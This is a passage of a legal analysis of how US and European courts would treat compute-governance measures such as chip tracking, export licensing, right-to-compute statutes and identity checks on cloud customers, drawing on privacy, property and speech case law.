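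Employees have more privacy at stake than the companies they work for. At a start-up with one engineer, the 2024 proposal's log of internet addresses and access times would show when and where that engineer worked. European law treats such a log as personal data even though the account belongs to a company.

The route to court also differs in Europe. A private party can challenge an EU law directly in the EU's courts only in narrow circumstances, for instance when a decision is addressed to it. A developer whose model the European Commission designates as posing a systemic risk could do so. A company covered only by a general rule usually has to sue in a national court, which can refer the question to the Court of Justice. *Volker und Markus Schecke*, the farm-subsidy case, began that way, when a farming partnership and a farmer sued the German state of Hesse.

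### What can a company claim?

American companies have weaker Fourth Amendment rights than people do. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court upheld a Federal Trade Commission demand that salt producers report how they were complying with an earlier order about their pricing. The Court held that companies have "no equality with individuals" in the right to privacy, and that an agency may ask for reports if it has the authority, the request is reasonably definite and the information is relevant. A demand for the location of exported chips or the size of a training run would meet those conditions with little difficulty.

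Property can be a better argument than privacy. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a pesticide maker objected to the government's using and disclosing test data that the law required it to submit. The Supreme Court agreed that trade secrets are property, so the government may owe compensation for disclosing them. Monsanto had a possible claim over data it submitted while the law guaranteed secrecy, but none over data it submitted knowing that the government might disclose them. The confidentiality clause in the Chip Security Act would therefore reassure companies and also give them a basis for suing if Commerce published their chip locations. But the remedy would normally be money, and companies would still have to report.

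In the EU, four articles of the Charter of Fundamental Rights cover the same interests. Article 7 protects private life, home and communications, and Article 8 protects personal data. Article 16 recognises the freedom to conduct a business, and Article 17 protects property, including intellectual property. Any limit on these rights must have a basis in law, respect their essence and pass the proportionality test.

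Companies can rarely use Article 8. In *Schecke*, the Court of Justice held that a legal person can rely on Articles 7 and 8 only so far as its official name identifies a human being. The partnership in that case met this condition because it bore its partners' names. But the Court left the publication rule in place for legal persons. It reasoned that companies already have heavier duties to publish information about themselves, and that checking whether each company's name identified someone would unreasonably burden the authorities.

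A cloud customer called Anna Keller Computing might thus have an Article 8 claim that the same business would lack under an invented name. Personal information in a company's file is protected whatever the company is called. In 2022, the Court of Justice struck down an EU rule that gave the general public access to registers of companies' beneficial owners, in cases that one owner and one company had brought in Luxembourg. The owners' names that a cloud provider collected would also be protected.

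The freedom to conduct a business covers every company, but it is easier to limit. Article 16 recognises it only "in accordance with Union law and national laws and practices". In *Sky Österreich* (2013), the Court of Justice upheld a duty on broadcasters with exclusive rights to an event to let rivals show short extracts of it, and noted that public authorities may limit this freedom in many ways. A company can still win if the burden is heavy enough. In *Scarlet Extended* (2011), a Belgian court had ordered an internet provider to filter all its customers' traffic for pirated music, permanently and at its own expense. The Court of Justice ruled against the order, partly because of the burden on the provider's business. A duty to inspect every customer's workload continuously would invite comparison with that filter, but a duty to keep files on a few dozen very large customers would not.

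The usual reason for protecting corporate data less is that privacy serves human dignity, which companies lack. That reasoning applies to any embarrassment from disclosing a chip inventory, but it has little bearing on the harm of a leak. A leak could harm a company more than a leak of personal data would harm most individuals, because a list of where the most valuable chips are would help thieves and foreign intelligence services. Companies therefore have a stronger case if they argue for secrecy and security as part of their property rights than if they claim a right to private life.

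### Foreigners abroad

Most American constitutional rights do not protect foreigners abroad. In *United States v. Verdugo-Urquidez* (1990), the Supreme Court ruled that the Fourth Amendment did not apply when American drug agents searched a Mexican citizen's homes in Mexico without a warrant while he was in custody in California. Under the lead opinion, "the people" whom the amendment protects are those who belong to the national community or have a substantial connection with it. A data centre in Malaysia could hardly use the Fourth Amendment to challenge an audit under the Chip Security Act. A Malaysian firm renting servers in Virginia has a better argument, because the search would take place on American soil.

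The First Amendment has a similar limit. An American programme against HIV funded only groups with a policy opposing prostitution, and in 2013 the Supreme Court held that this condition violated the rights of American groups. Those groups then sought the same freedom for their foreign affiliates. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2020), the Court refused by five votes to three, because the affiliates were legally separate and foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights. A multinational cloud company's protection will therefore depend largely on which company in the group has to file the report.

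Even American companies have no constitutional right to sell abroad. In *Buttfield v. Stranahan* (1904), a case about imported tea that fell below an official quality standard, the Supreme Court held that "no individual has a vested right to trade with foreign nations". Courts have since relied on the principle for exports too, so Nvidia would fail if it claimed a right to ship processors to Singapore. But the power to forbid a sale doesn't let the government attach any condition it likes to a licence. A licence that required the buyer or seller to give up free speech would still raise a First Amendment question.

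American compute rules mostly burden people with the fewest rights under the US Constitution. The cloud proposal called for files on foreign customers, the November 2026 rule depends on whether a company is headquartered in China, and the Chip Security Act covers chips outside the United States. But the cloud proposal would also affect Americans, because a provider cannot tell who is foreign without checking everyone to some degree. An American customer who had to prove he was not foreign would have a stronger claim than most of the foreign customers the proposal targeted.

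European courts are more open to foreigners. Bank Mellat, an Iranian company, brought its own case in London and won. Most rights in the EU Charter belong to "everyone", so a Chinese firm renting chips in Frankfurt could use many of the same arguments as a German one.

### How far American judges defer on export rules

Companies most often challenge regulators under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which makes federal agencies consult the public on new rules and allows courts to set aside arbitrary decisions. Congress exempted the functions that Commerce exercises under the 2018 export statute from both requirements, apart from two provisions on penalties (50 USC 4821). The bureau that issued the November rule is taking comments on it, but did not have to. A data centre operator could not ask a court to strike down the rule's compute threshold on the ground that officials chose it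 carelessly.

Challengers can still argue that officials acted outside their powers altogether, but this seldom succeeds. In the D.C. Circuit's *Changji Esquel Textile Co. v. Raimondo* (2022), a Chinese textile company challenged its place on the Entity List, which restricts exports to named foreign companies. Commerce had listed it for using forced labour, which the company denied using. Because the APA was unavailable, the company had to argue that the department had clearly exceeded the statute. The appeal judges refused to suspend the listing while the case continued. They did not have to decide whether the accusation was true, which the company could obviously have contested under the APA.

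A rule issued under a different statute gets ordinary review. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets the President restrict dealings with foreigners in a declared emergency, supported American export controls for years while an older export law had lapsed. The D.C. Circuit (2010) observed that IEEPA does not address judicial review, and that the APA allows review of final agency action unless another law rules it out. The January 2021 order behind the cloud proposal invoked IEEPA. If Commerce ever completes the identity checks under that statute, providers could probably challenge them as arbitrary, starting with the missing compute threshold.

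The government might reply that the checks are a foreign-affairs function, which the APA exempts from public consultation. In March 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio declared that trade and border controls in general belong in that category. Trade lawyers interviewed for Export Compliance Daily's *Notice Removing Trade From APA Review Ultimately Subject to Court Review* (2025) expected the courts to decide the exemption's scope for themselves.

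Courts can still hear constitutional claims despite these exemptions. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), the Supreme Court held that Congress had barred ordinary review of the CIA's decision to dismiss an employee, but had not clearly barred review of his constitutional claims. The D.C. Circuit reasoned similarly in *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Investment* (2014), after President Obama ordered a Chinese-owned American company to sell four wind-farm projects near a naval training site in Oregon. Although the statute barred review of the President's decision, the court ruled that the company should have received notice, the unclassified evidence and a chance to respond to it, because it already owned the projects.

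Ownership may matter in the same way for chips. A company that has only applied to export them has little legal interest at stake. But an American company that bought its processors before the November rule, and now needs a licence to keep using them for the same customers, already has property at stake. It might win a hearing, but *Ralls* gives it no right to keep those customers.

### TikTok and the government's "informed judgment"

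A national security law can also face a speech claim, as it did in the Supreme Court case *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025). In 2024, Congress prohibited American companies from distributing or hosting TikTok unless its Chinese parent, ByteDance, sold it. The app had more than 170 million American users. TikTok and some of its users argued that the law in effect banned a medium of expression. The Court heard the case on 10 January 2025 and unanimously upheld the law a week later.

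In TikTok v. Garland, the Supreme Court assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment applied. It used intermediate scrutiny because the law regulated who controlled the company, regardless of what anyone posted, and the government's aim of stopping China from collecting Americans' data was unrelated to the content of the videos. The appeal court had assumed that strict scrutiny applied and had still upheld the law.

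TikTok replied that China had easier ways of getting the data and was unlikely to use this one. The justices gave substantial weight to Congress's prediction, since evidence on such threats is hard to obtain, and asked only whether Congress had drawn a reasonable inference from substantial evidence. TikTok also argued that other apps collected as much data. A similar argument succeeded for Bank Mellat in Britain, but the justices rejected it because the government may tackle a problem in stages and had good reason to single out an app of this size under a foreign adversary's control. Milder options, such as disclosure rules or limits on data sharing, did not change the result, because under intermediate scrutiny the law need only avoid burdening substantially more speech than necessary.

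A government defending chip tracking would cite nearly all of this. Chip tracking has a more remote link to speech than the TikTok law did, so a court might not apply even intermediate scrutiny. The justices also stressed that the TikTok law had passed with "striking bipartisan support", and the Chip Security Act, which a committee approved unanimously, would have similar support. A rule made by the executive branch alone would lack that support, and California has no special knowledge of foreign threats that judges would defer to.

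The comparison is limited because the justices called their holding narrow and said that a law aimed at any other speaker would need its own inquiry. The TikTok case was about keeping data from a foreign government, while compute rules gather data for the American one, so the ruling has little bearing on privacy. Justice Gorsuch, who agreed with the result, doubted that the law was content-neutral and praised his colleagues for ignoring classified evidence that TikTok's lawyers could not see. A government that defended a compute threshold only with secret intelligence could meet the same resistance. The aftermath also showed a drawback of deference, because President Trump postponed enforcement of the TikTok law several times in 2025, which is hard to reconcile with an urgent danger.

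Courts have not always deferred to the government on national security, even over TikTok. In 2020, President Trump used IEEPA to prohibit transactions with ByteDance, and federal judges blocked the prohibitions because they went beyond what IEEPA allows. In an older case closer to computing, a federal appeal panel ruled in 1999 that requiring licences to export encryption source code restrained speech unconstitutionally, though the full court withdrew the ruling to rehear the case and the government then relaxed its rules. The panel could treat source code as expression because people write and read it, which would be much harder to argue for a graphics processor.

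### Why Europe keeps security measures under review

A national security purpose does not by itself take a national measure outside EU law, even though the EU's treaties leave national security to the member states. The Court of Justice held this in *Privacy International* (2020), a case about a British law under which ministers could order telephone companies to hand records of everyone's communications to the intelligence agencies. Britain, like several other governments, argued that the treaties put its surveillance laws beyond the Court. The Court disagreed, holding that a law that makes private companies process their customers' data falls within the EU's privacy rules. It then applied the proportionality test and found the wholesale transfer unlawful.

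The ruling leaves one exception, for data that a state's own agencies collect directly, without placing duties on companies. National constitutions and the European Convention on Human Rights govern that collection instead. Compute rules as governments now design them could not qualify for the exception, because they work through cloud providers, chip owners and developers. National security still counts heavily in the cases the ruling covers. On the same day, in *La Quadrature du Net*, the Court accepted that a serious threat to national security can justify data retention that fighting crime cannot.

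Rules that affect only companies may fall outside the Charter. If a member state asked only for serial numbers and data-centre addresses, there might be no personal data and so no data-protection claim. The owner could then use its business and property rights under the Charter only if it showed that some other EU law governed the measure. Otherwise, it would have to rely on its national constitution.

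### Montana writes the test into a statute

Some American legislators have tried to settle the level of scrutiny in advance. Montana's governor signed the first "right to compute" law on 16 April 2025, according to the Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025). Under the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), state restrictions on privately owning or using computational resources for lawful purposes must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". Under the Act, a compelling interest must be of the highest order and one the state cannot achieve through less restrictive means. So a regulation that courts would normally review on a rational basis must pass strict scrutiny.

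The Act defines computational resources to include hardware, software, networks and cloud services. It covers government laws, permits, conditions and administrative practices that restrict the use of these resources by an owner or the owner's "invitees". It gives four examples of compelling interests: risk policies for infrastructure that AI controls, action against fraud, protection from harmful deepfakes, and action against nuisances that data centres cause. Catastrophic misuse of a model is not among them, but the list is not exhaustive.

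It is unclear how the Act would treat compute monitoring. If Montana made cloud companies identify customers before renting them chips, the Act would probably apply, because that would be a condition on use. A duty to file a report after a training run does not obviously restrict anyone's use, so the state would argue that the Act does not apply. The Act's central sentence is also ambiguous. It describes the restrictions as ones that infringe citizens' fundamental rights to property and free expression, which could mean either that a claimant must first prove an infringement or that every restriction counts as one. It is also unclear whether "citizens" includes companies and foreign customers.

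Other states have considered copies, most of them close to a model bill, ALEC's *Right to Compute Act*, from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group that drafts legislation for the states. None appears to have become law so far:

- New Hampshire's House rejected a constitutional amendment proposed in 2025. A bill followed in 2026, and Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026) lists it as sent for further study in place of enactment.
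- Ohio's bill was still in a House committee in the spring of 2026, and South Carolina and Virginia had bills of their own.
- Idaho's attempt failed in committee, according to Gizmodo's *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US as Electricity Bills Skyrocket*.

The New Hampshire bill would have applied to monitoring better than Montana's Act, because it based the right on the state constitution's protection of privacy as well as property and expression.

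Supporters of a right to compute want the state to bear the burden of proof. Barkley and Chinault, in *Right to Compute Explained*, compare computers with the printing press and argue that government should punish harmful conduct, such as fraud, rather than restrict computing capacity. They accept that the threshold in SB 1047, a California bill and forerunner of today's developer laws, covered only the largest companies, but they fear it would have set a precedent for lower thresholds. ALEC, supporting the New Hampshire bill, listed extensive reporting duties among the burdens that deter businesses from using AI.

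Critics respond that the standard is too high for everyday government. Local Solutions Support Center's *State Legislatures Attempt to Restrict Local Governments from Regulating AI* (2026) points out that most of the bills would apply the standard to any local rule, fee or condition that restricts AI. A county that wanted to limit a data centre's noise or water use could face a lawsuit over each measure. Montana's exception for nuisances addresses part of this objection.

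The disagreement over whether to regulate capacity or conduct is harder to resolve. Fraud leaves a victim who can complain, so the law can act after the harm. The case for monitoring large training runs is that the harm might be too great to wait for, and that the number of chips is one of the few things officials can observe beforehand. Someone who thinks that danger is remote will prefer rules on conduct. The developer laws apply only to runs that need tens of thousands of chips, so neither position has much bearing on a family's home server, which Barkley and Chinault offer as an example of what permits could threaten.

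Support for restricting data centres has recently been stronger in state legislatures. Babwah Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, counted 28 new state laws on data centres by 1 July. Many of them gave states more control over building and running the centres, and both parties enacted restrictions.

Even a strong state right-to-compute law would leave most of the rules in this field untouched. The federal Constitution makes valid federal law supreme over state law, so a Montana company that needs a licence under the November export rule cannot use the Act to challenge it. The Act itself covers only state and local bodies and disclaims any effect on federal law. An ordinary statute also cannot bind the legislature that passed it, so Montana's legislature could adopt a compute-reporting law next year and exempt that law from the Act. The Act mainly restrains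 agencies, counties and towns, which cannot repeal it. New Hampshire's failed constitutional amendment would have bound the legislature too.

The federal government also threatens the state laws that do regulate developers. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the creation of an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws that his administration considers too burdensome. The federal government may therefore sue California and New York, arguing that federal law displaces their laws or that their laws interfere with commerce between states. Such a suit could succeed without involving anyone's privacy, property or speech rights.

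## Would identity checks on cloud customers survive?

The US government has required banks to keep files on their customers since the early 1970s, so a know-your-customer duty for cloud providers has closer precedents than any other compute rule. A rule like the 2024 Commerce proposal would require a cloud provider to identify its customers, keep a file on each one, and give the file to officials in some circumstances. In both systems, the duty to keep the file is fairly easy to defend, and most of the difficulty is in how officials get access to it.

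### Bank files and the third-party doctrine

The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 let the Treasury require banks to record their customers' identities and transactions and to report large cash dealings. Bankers, depositors and the American Civil Liberties Union challenged these requirements, but the Supreme Court upheld them by six votes to three in *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974).

The justices did not regard the record-keeping duty as a search, because the banks kept the records and officials still needed a subpoena or other legal process to see them. The reports did give the government information about cash transactions above $10,000, but the Court found them reasonable because they contained a limited set of facts about a kind of transaction that Congress had grounds to suspect. It approved reports of money crossing the border even more readily, given Congress's broad power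 over foreign commerce. A government defending a file on foreign cloud customers would cite that part of the ruling.

The six-justice majority depended on the votes of Lewis Powell and Harry Blackmun. They could accept a $10,000 reporting threshold, but warned that a significant extension of the duty to report would raise difficult constitutional questions, because a person's financial dealings reveal much about his activities, associations and beliefs.

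*Shultz* mostly concerned the banks' rights. The Court did not decide whether depositors could object to the domestic reports, because none had claimed to make transactions large enough to be reported. It ruled on a customer's rights two years later, in *United States v. Miller* (1976). Treasury agents investigating Mitch Miller's untaxed whiskey business in Georgia had obtained his cheques, deposit slips and statements from two banks, using subpoenas that he called defective. The Court held by seven votes to two that he could not object even if the subpoenas were defective, because the papers were the banks' business records, he had handed over the information voluntarily, and he took the risk that the banks would pass it on. In 1979 the Court applied the same reasoning to the telephone numbers a person dials. These two rulings established the third-party doctrine.

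Congress thought the result too harsh and in 1978 gave bank customers a statutory right to notice of many federal requests. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 covers cloud customers. It lets officials subpoena a subscriber's name, address, means of payment, session times and assigned internet address, and the 2024 proposal listed similar fields. Investigators can therefore already get most of this information for one suspect at a time, if the provider holds it. The proposal would have made providers collect it in advance for every foreign customer. The Act also bars providers from giving customer records to the government without legal process or an exception, so a regulation requiring routine reports would have to fit within the Act or rest on a newer statute that overrode it.

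### How Carpenter and Chatrie narrowed the doctrine

The doctrine worked tolerably for cheques, but phone companies now hold a record of where almost everyone has been. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), police investigating robberies had obtained a suspect's phone-location records from his carriers without a warrant. The records located him about 101 times a day, to within an area of an eighth of a square mile to four square miles. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that obtaining seven days of such records was a search. Chief Justice Roberts declined to apply *Miller* because the records were far more revealing than bank papers, and because a person does not really "share" his location by carrying a phone when modern life is hardly possible without one. He wrote that the decision left *Miller* in place and did not consider collection for foreign affairs or national security.

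On 29 June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court extended *Carpenter* in *Chatrie v. United States*. In 2019, a man had robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia. The police had no suspect, so they obtained a "geofence" warrant ordering Google to disclose which phones had been within 150 metres of the building around the time of the robbery. Google had this information because hundreds of millions of users had switched on Location History, which logged a phone's position about every two minutes, to within about 20 metres. Google first gave the police anonymous data on 19 users, then more detail on nine, and finally three names, including Okello Chatrie's.

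The justices held, six to three, that the police had carried out a search. The government argued that two hours of data was too little to count. Justice Kagan wrote for the majority that the Fourth Amendment does not depend on how much information officials obtain, and that two hours of data is enough to show a visit to a psychiatrist or a political rally. The government also argued that users had chosen to switch the service on, and that about two-thirds of account holders had not. She replied that nearly everything on a phone requires a choice like that, and that Google had pressed users to turn the service on without telling them how much it would record. She added that Location History belongs to the user more than a carrier's records do, because people consult it like a diary, and that it therefore resembles the emails, documents and photographs they store on a company's servers.

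The Court did not decide whether the warrant was valid, and sent that question back to the appeal court. It also did not say which other kinds of stored data the ruling protects. Justice Alito warned in dissent that its logic could extend to Amazon purchases, Google searches and Venmo payments, although he thought the third-party doctrine still clearly covered those. WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* (2026), a law firm's analysis, predicts that courts will protect data more readily the more users treat it as their own and the more it reveals about their personal activities. Chatrie may not benefit from the ruling, because courts usually admit evidence that police gathered in good faith under a warrant, as NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) points out.

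### Does a cloud account resemble a person's movements?

The Fourth Amendment does not protect most of a cloud customer's identity file. The customer shares its name, its owners' names and its card number, in the ordinary sense of sharing, so that the provider can identify and bill it. These facts do not show where anyone went, and they are the modern equivalent of the bank records in United States v. Miller.

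Usage data is a little harder to classify. It is the provider's own record, but phone carriers also generate location records for their own purposes, and the government still lost in *Carpenter*. Chip-hours differ from location records because they reveal little about anyone's private life. They might show a competitor that a firm is training something large, but that is a commercial secret and better defended as property.

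The log of internet addresses and access times is the weakest part of the 2024 design, because an internet address often reveals a rough location. Like phone records, the log is retrospective and covers people whom nobody suspects. It is much cruder than Location History, since it records an address only when someone connects. Before *Chatrie*, several federal appeals courts had also refused to protect internet addresses. But if a court accepted that the log was location data, the government could no longer rely on its being short or sparse. Commerce could avoid the argument by dropping the log, or by recording only the address from which a customer opened the account.

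Customers' content counts as private because it closely resembles the stored documents that Justice Kagan used as her example of private material. Identity checks do not involve content, and drafters have good reason to keep it out of them.

Companies would find *Chatrie* hard to rely on for two other reasons. Its reasoning concerns "the ordinary things cell-phone users do", which do not include renting a thousand graphics processors. The majority also worried that the government could follow citizens into clinics and private homes, and a company has no such movements to track.

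The vote count supports the same conclusion. Justice Kagan's opinion had only five votes, including her own. The sixth vote came from Neil Gorsuch, who would abandon the third-party doctrine and ask whether officials searched a person's own "papers or effects". That approach might help a customer whose stored model officials copied, but it would do less for one objecting to a file that the provider had compiled about them. State courts have not all abandoned the doctrine for digital records. William S. Fallon, a lawyer at the firm Robinson+Cole, notes that Pennsylvania's highest court held in *Commonwealth v. Kurtz* (2025) that people generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in unprotected Google search records. That ruling came before *Chatrie*, but a search history reveals far more about a person's private life than an invoice for computing power does.

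A customer's Fourth Amendment challenge to a plain identity file would therefore very probably fail. The provider has a better claim.

### The hotel registers of Los Angeles

Los Angeles required hotels to record each guest's name and address, the size of the party, the guest's vehicle and number plate, arrival and departure times, the room number, the rate and the payment method. Guests who paid cash, arrived without a reservation or took a room for less than 12 hours had to show identification. Hotels had to keep the register for 90 days and show it to any police officer who asked. An owner who refused committed a crime punishable by up to six months in jail and a $1,000 fine. The city wanted to deter prostitution, drug dealing and other crimes by people who preferred not to give their names.

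A group of motel owners, including Naranjibhai and Ramilaben Patel, sued over the inspections but did not object to keeping the register. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled for them 5–4. Justice Sotomayor treated the inspections as administrative searches, so the police did not need a warrant based on suspicion. But owners must have a chance to put the demand to a neutral decision-maker before facing a penalty for refusing it, which is called pre-compliance review. Under the city's rule, an owner could only comply or risk arrest on the spot, so officers could harass a motel by searching it ten times a day.

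The remedy was modest. An officer could bring an administrative subpoena, which may be a simple form that needs no evidence of wrongdoing. Most owners would hand over the register at once. An owner who objected could ask an administrative judge to cancel the subpoena, and the police could guard the register in the meantime if they feared he would alter it. The ruling did not apply to emergencies or to owners who consented.

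The city also argued that hotels are a closely regulated industry, a class of business in which US law allows some inspections without a warrant. The majority replied that the Court had recognised only four such industries: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and vehicle junkyards. It held that rules about licences, taxes and clean sheets did not make hotels closely regulated. Justice Scalia dissented, pointing to centuries of laws that had treated innkeepers differently from other businesses. Justice Alito, also dissenting, objected to striking down the whole inspection rule when some uses of it would plainly be lawful.

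A cloud rule would closely parallel the one in *Patel*, with the provider in place of the hotel, the customer file in place of the guest register, and the Commerce Department in place of the police. The Court expressly left the record-keeping duty alone, so requiring providers to keep customer files looks safe. A clause letting officials demand any file at any time, and penalizing providers that don't comply immediately, would fail as the Los Angeles rule did. This would be easy to fix, because Commerce already has subpoena powers under the 2018 export statute. A rule could require officials to use them for every demand and give providers, say, ten days to object. A provider could also indirectly defend a customer by objecting to a demand for its own records, though *Patel* doesn't require it to.

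### Reports to the government

*Patel* is less useful when the rule makes the provider send in its files routinely, because no officer comes to inspect them and the provider has no individual demand to contest. *Shultz* allowed the government to require such reports for large cash transactions, and later cases test how far that permission goes.

In 2018 New York City passed an ordinance requiring Airbnb and its competitors to send the city a monthly report on every listing, with the host's name, address and earnings. A federal judge blocked it in January 2019, before it took effect, ruling that the companies were likely to win under the Fourth Amendment. He relied on *Patel* and was troubled that the city would collect an entire industry's customer records every month without suspecting any particular host. The city later agreed to narrower reports, which left out homes rented out for only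 a few nights a quarter.

The Corporate Transparency Act went further and mostly succeeded. Congress passed it in 2021 to expose shell companies. It required tens of millions of firms to give the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) the name, date of birth, address and identity-document number of everyone who controlled the firm or owned at least a quarter of it. A federal judge in Alabama struck it down in March 2024, ruling that Congress lacked the power to pass it. A year later a judge in Michigan held that it violated the Fourth Amendment as an unreasonable search.

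The Eleventh Circuit reversed the Alabama ruling on 16 December 2025 in *National Small Business United v. U.S. Department of the Treasury*. It held that Congress could regulate anonymous corporate dealings as commerce, and it relied on *Shultz* for the Fourth Amendment question. The court found that the Act was a "uniform reporting requirement" that left officials no discretion over whom to ask, and that it demanded no more detail than the bank reports in the 1974 case. It also noted that only certain agencies could obtain the data, and only on request. The Treasury had to protect the data from leaks, and government auditors had to check how officials used it. The plaintiffs had challenged the Act as a whole, which is a hard case to win, so a particular company could still argue that the Act was unreasonable as applied to it.

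By then little of the Act remained in practice. In March 2025 FinCEN had exempted American companies and American owners, which released more than 99 per cent of the firms that originally had to report, according to a government audit that Holland & Knight (2026) summarise. In August 2026 FinCEN made the exemption permanent and announced that it would delete the information Americans had already filed. Only foreign companies registered to do business in the United States must still report, and only about their foreign owners (Morrison Foerster, *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies*, 2026). The government then urged the Supreme Court not to hear the small businesses' appeal because the new rule might have ended the dispute (MLex, *New rule may render Corporate Transparency Act case moot*). On 5 October 2026 the Court declined to hear that case and a second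 one from the National Federation of Independent Business (MLex, *Corporate Transparency Act cases declined by US Supreme Court*, 2026). Refusing to hear a case sets no precedent, so the Eleventh Circuit's ruling binds courts only in Alabama, Florida and Georgia.

That ruling is the best American authority for a cloud KYC rule. The Act is now closer to the 2024 proposal, since what remains of it covers only foreigners, as the proposal did. But the proposal would have required more information. The Act requires four facts about each owner, which rarely change, whereas a log of access times grows every day. The judges said the Act's information was no more detailed than in *Shultz*, which would be hard to say of such a log.

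Justice Powell's warning about extending the bank reports became relevant again in March 2025, when FinCEN ordered currency exchanges, cheque cashers and similar businesses in 30 postal districts near the Mexican border to report cash transactions above $200. The ordinary threshold is still $10,000, the figure the Court approved in *Shultz* in 1974, when it was worth about $65,000 in today's money. Small businesses in California and Texas sued, arguing that the Treasury had skipped public consultation, ignored the cost and violated the Fourth Amendment. That spring, federal judges in San Antonio and San Diego blocked the order for the businesses that had sued in their courts. FinCEN renewed the order in September 2025 with a threshold of $1,000. The early rulings were provisional, and no appeal court appears to have decided whether a threshold that low violates the Constitution.

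The border order suggests that cloud rules would be at risk if their reporting threshold were too low. The order covered people sending modest sums to relatives, and because it applied on one street and not the next, the government could not easily call it uniform. A duty to report every foreign customer who rents a server for $20 a month would similarly cover small transactions.

### Phone cards and ownership registers in Europe

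European judges hold that a law interferes with private life simply by making a company store a customer's name, and that the state must justify it. They do not ask whether the customer gave up his privacy by dealing with the company.

Since 2004, Germany has required phone companies to record every customer's number, name, address and date of birth, including for buyers of prepaid SIM cards, whom the companies don't need to identify for billing. Patrick and Jonas Breyer, who campaign for civil liberties, objected that this abolished anonymous communication for everyone to catch a few. In *Breyer v. Germany* (2020), the European Court of Human Rights ruled against them by six votes to one.

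The judges accepted that the law affected the whole population, but they called the interference limited. The companies stored no record of who called whom or where a phone had been, and nobody could build a profile of a person from the stored data. Authorities could consult the data only where another law permitted it and for listed purposes, such as preventing danger or prosecuting crime. Independent data-protection bodies supervised them. European countries also disagreed about registering SIM cards, which gave Germany more latitude. The dissenting judge, Carlo Ranzoni, thought the safeguards on access were too weak for a database that covered nearly everyone.

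His objection found support in Germany within months. In May 2020 the German Constitutional Court struck down the provisions that let police and intelligence agencies request this kind of subscriber data by hand, because the law did not require a concrete danger or an initial suspicion in each case. The court did not object to the collection itself, which it had upheld in 2012. Under German doctrine, which the judges compare to a double door, a law must justify both the company's disclosure and the agency's retrieval.

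The Court of Justice of the European Union reached the opposite result on ownership registers in *WM and Sovim* (2022). Since 2015, EU law had required member states to record the beneficial owners of companies and to let outsiders see the entries if they could show a legitimate interest. A 2018 amendment opened the registers to any member of the public. WM, a manager, told a Luxembourg court that publication would expose him and his family to a risk of kidnapping and fraud, and Sovim, a company, also asked to restrict access to its entry. The Luxembourg court referred the cases to the Court of Justice, which declared the 2018 change invalid.

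The judges called the interference serious because an unlimited number of people could learn about someone's wealth and investments, then copy the information and pass it on. The European Commission had explained that "legitimate interest" was hard to define, but the Court said this was no reason to open the register to everyone. It also said that fighting money laundering is mainly a task for public authorities and banks, which kept their access. In 2024 the EU rebuilt the registers around legitimate interest, and the new law presumes that journalists and anti-corruption groups have such an interest.

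Both laws required the collection of fairly similar basic facts, and both aimed to fight crime. But the German data went only to named authorities for defined purposes, while anyone with an internet connection could read the Luxembourg register. The type of information also mattered somewhat, since an ownership entry reveals wealth, unlike a phone contract.

A European KYC rule modelled on *Breyer* would probably pass if it kept the files private and set conditions for access. It should not let the public search for who rents chips, though researchers and journalists might welcome that. Access logs would again be harder to justify. The Court of Justice held in 2020 that states may require communications companies to keep the civil identity of all users to fight any crime. For the internet addresses assigned to a connection, it required a serious crime or a threat to public security, and in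 2024 it relaxed this only where the stored addresses cannot reveal anything about a person's private life. Cloud hosting differs somewhat from internet access, but judges would very likely start from this distinction between identity and address data.

### Every customer, or only the large ones?

Necessity matters most to a European or Canadian court, and whether identity checks pass that test depends on the government's aim. Suppose the checks applied only to customers who rent at least 100 H100 chips for 30 days. At 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP a second per chip, that cluster would perform just over 10^23 FLOP in 30 days, the EU's guideline size for a general-purpose model. It would need almost eight years to reach 10^25. At an assumed price of $2.50 per chip-hour, the rent would be about $180,000 a month, so customers who spend less than that on chips would be exempt. The largest cloud companies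 have millions of customers, and only a tiny fraction rent that much. If the aim is to find out who trains powerful models, a duty to identify every customer easily fails the necessity test, because the milder rule misses almost nothing relevant. The provider would have to add up accounts under common control, as the November export rule already does for linked data centres.

Hackers may need only one server, so a rule that covered only customers renting more than a set number of chips would exempt most of the hackers it is meant to catch. A government could then justify checking small customers, but it would have to settle for less information about them, perhaps a verified name and a means of payment. The 2024 proposal would have let Commerce exempt a provider from the identity checks if the provider ran an approved programme to detect and stop abuse of its service. That is awkward for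 the proposal's defenders, because by offering the exemption its drafters admitted that a milder measure works well enough for at least some providers. The British Treasury lost to Bank Mellat after a similar admission about other banks.

| Design | United States | Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Large accounts, provider keeps the file | Very likely to survive if officials use subpoenas | Very likely to survive with conditions on access |
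| Every customer, provider keeps the file | Likely to survive; the access log is the weak point | Defensible against hackers with few fields; not as an AI measure |
| Large accounts, provider reports | Likely to survive, on *Shultz* and the Eleventh Circuit's ruling | Probably survives if the report is short |
| Every customer, provider reports | Doubtful, as with Airbnb and the border order | Likely to fail |

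The table assumes that a court reaches the constitutional question. American courts don't apply a necessity test to reporting duties. They ask only whether the information is limited and reasonably relevant, so the floor matters there mainly because it reduces the amount of data, whereas in Europe it may decide the case.

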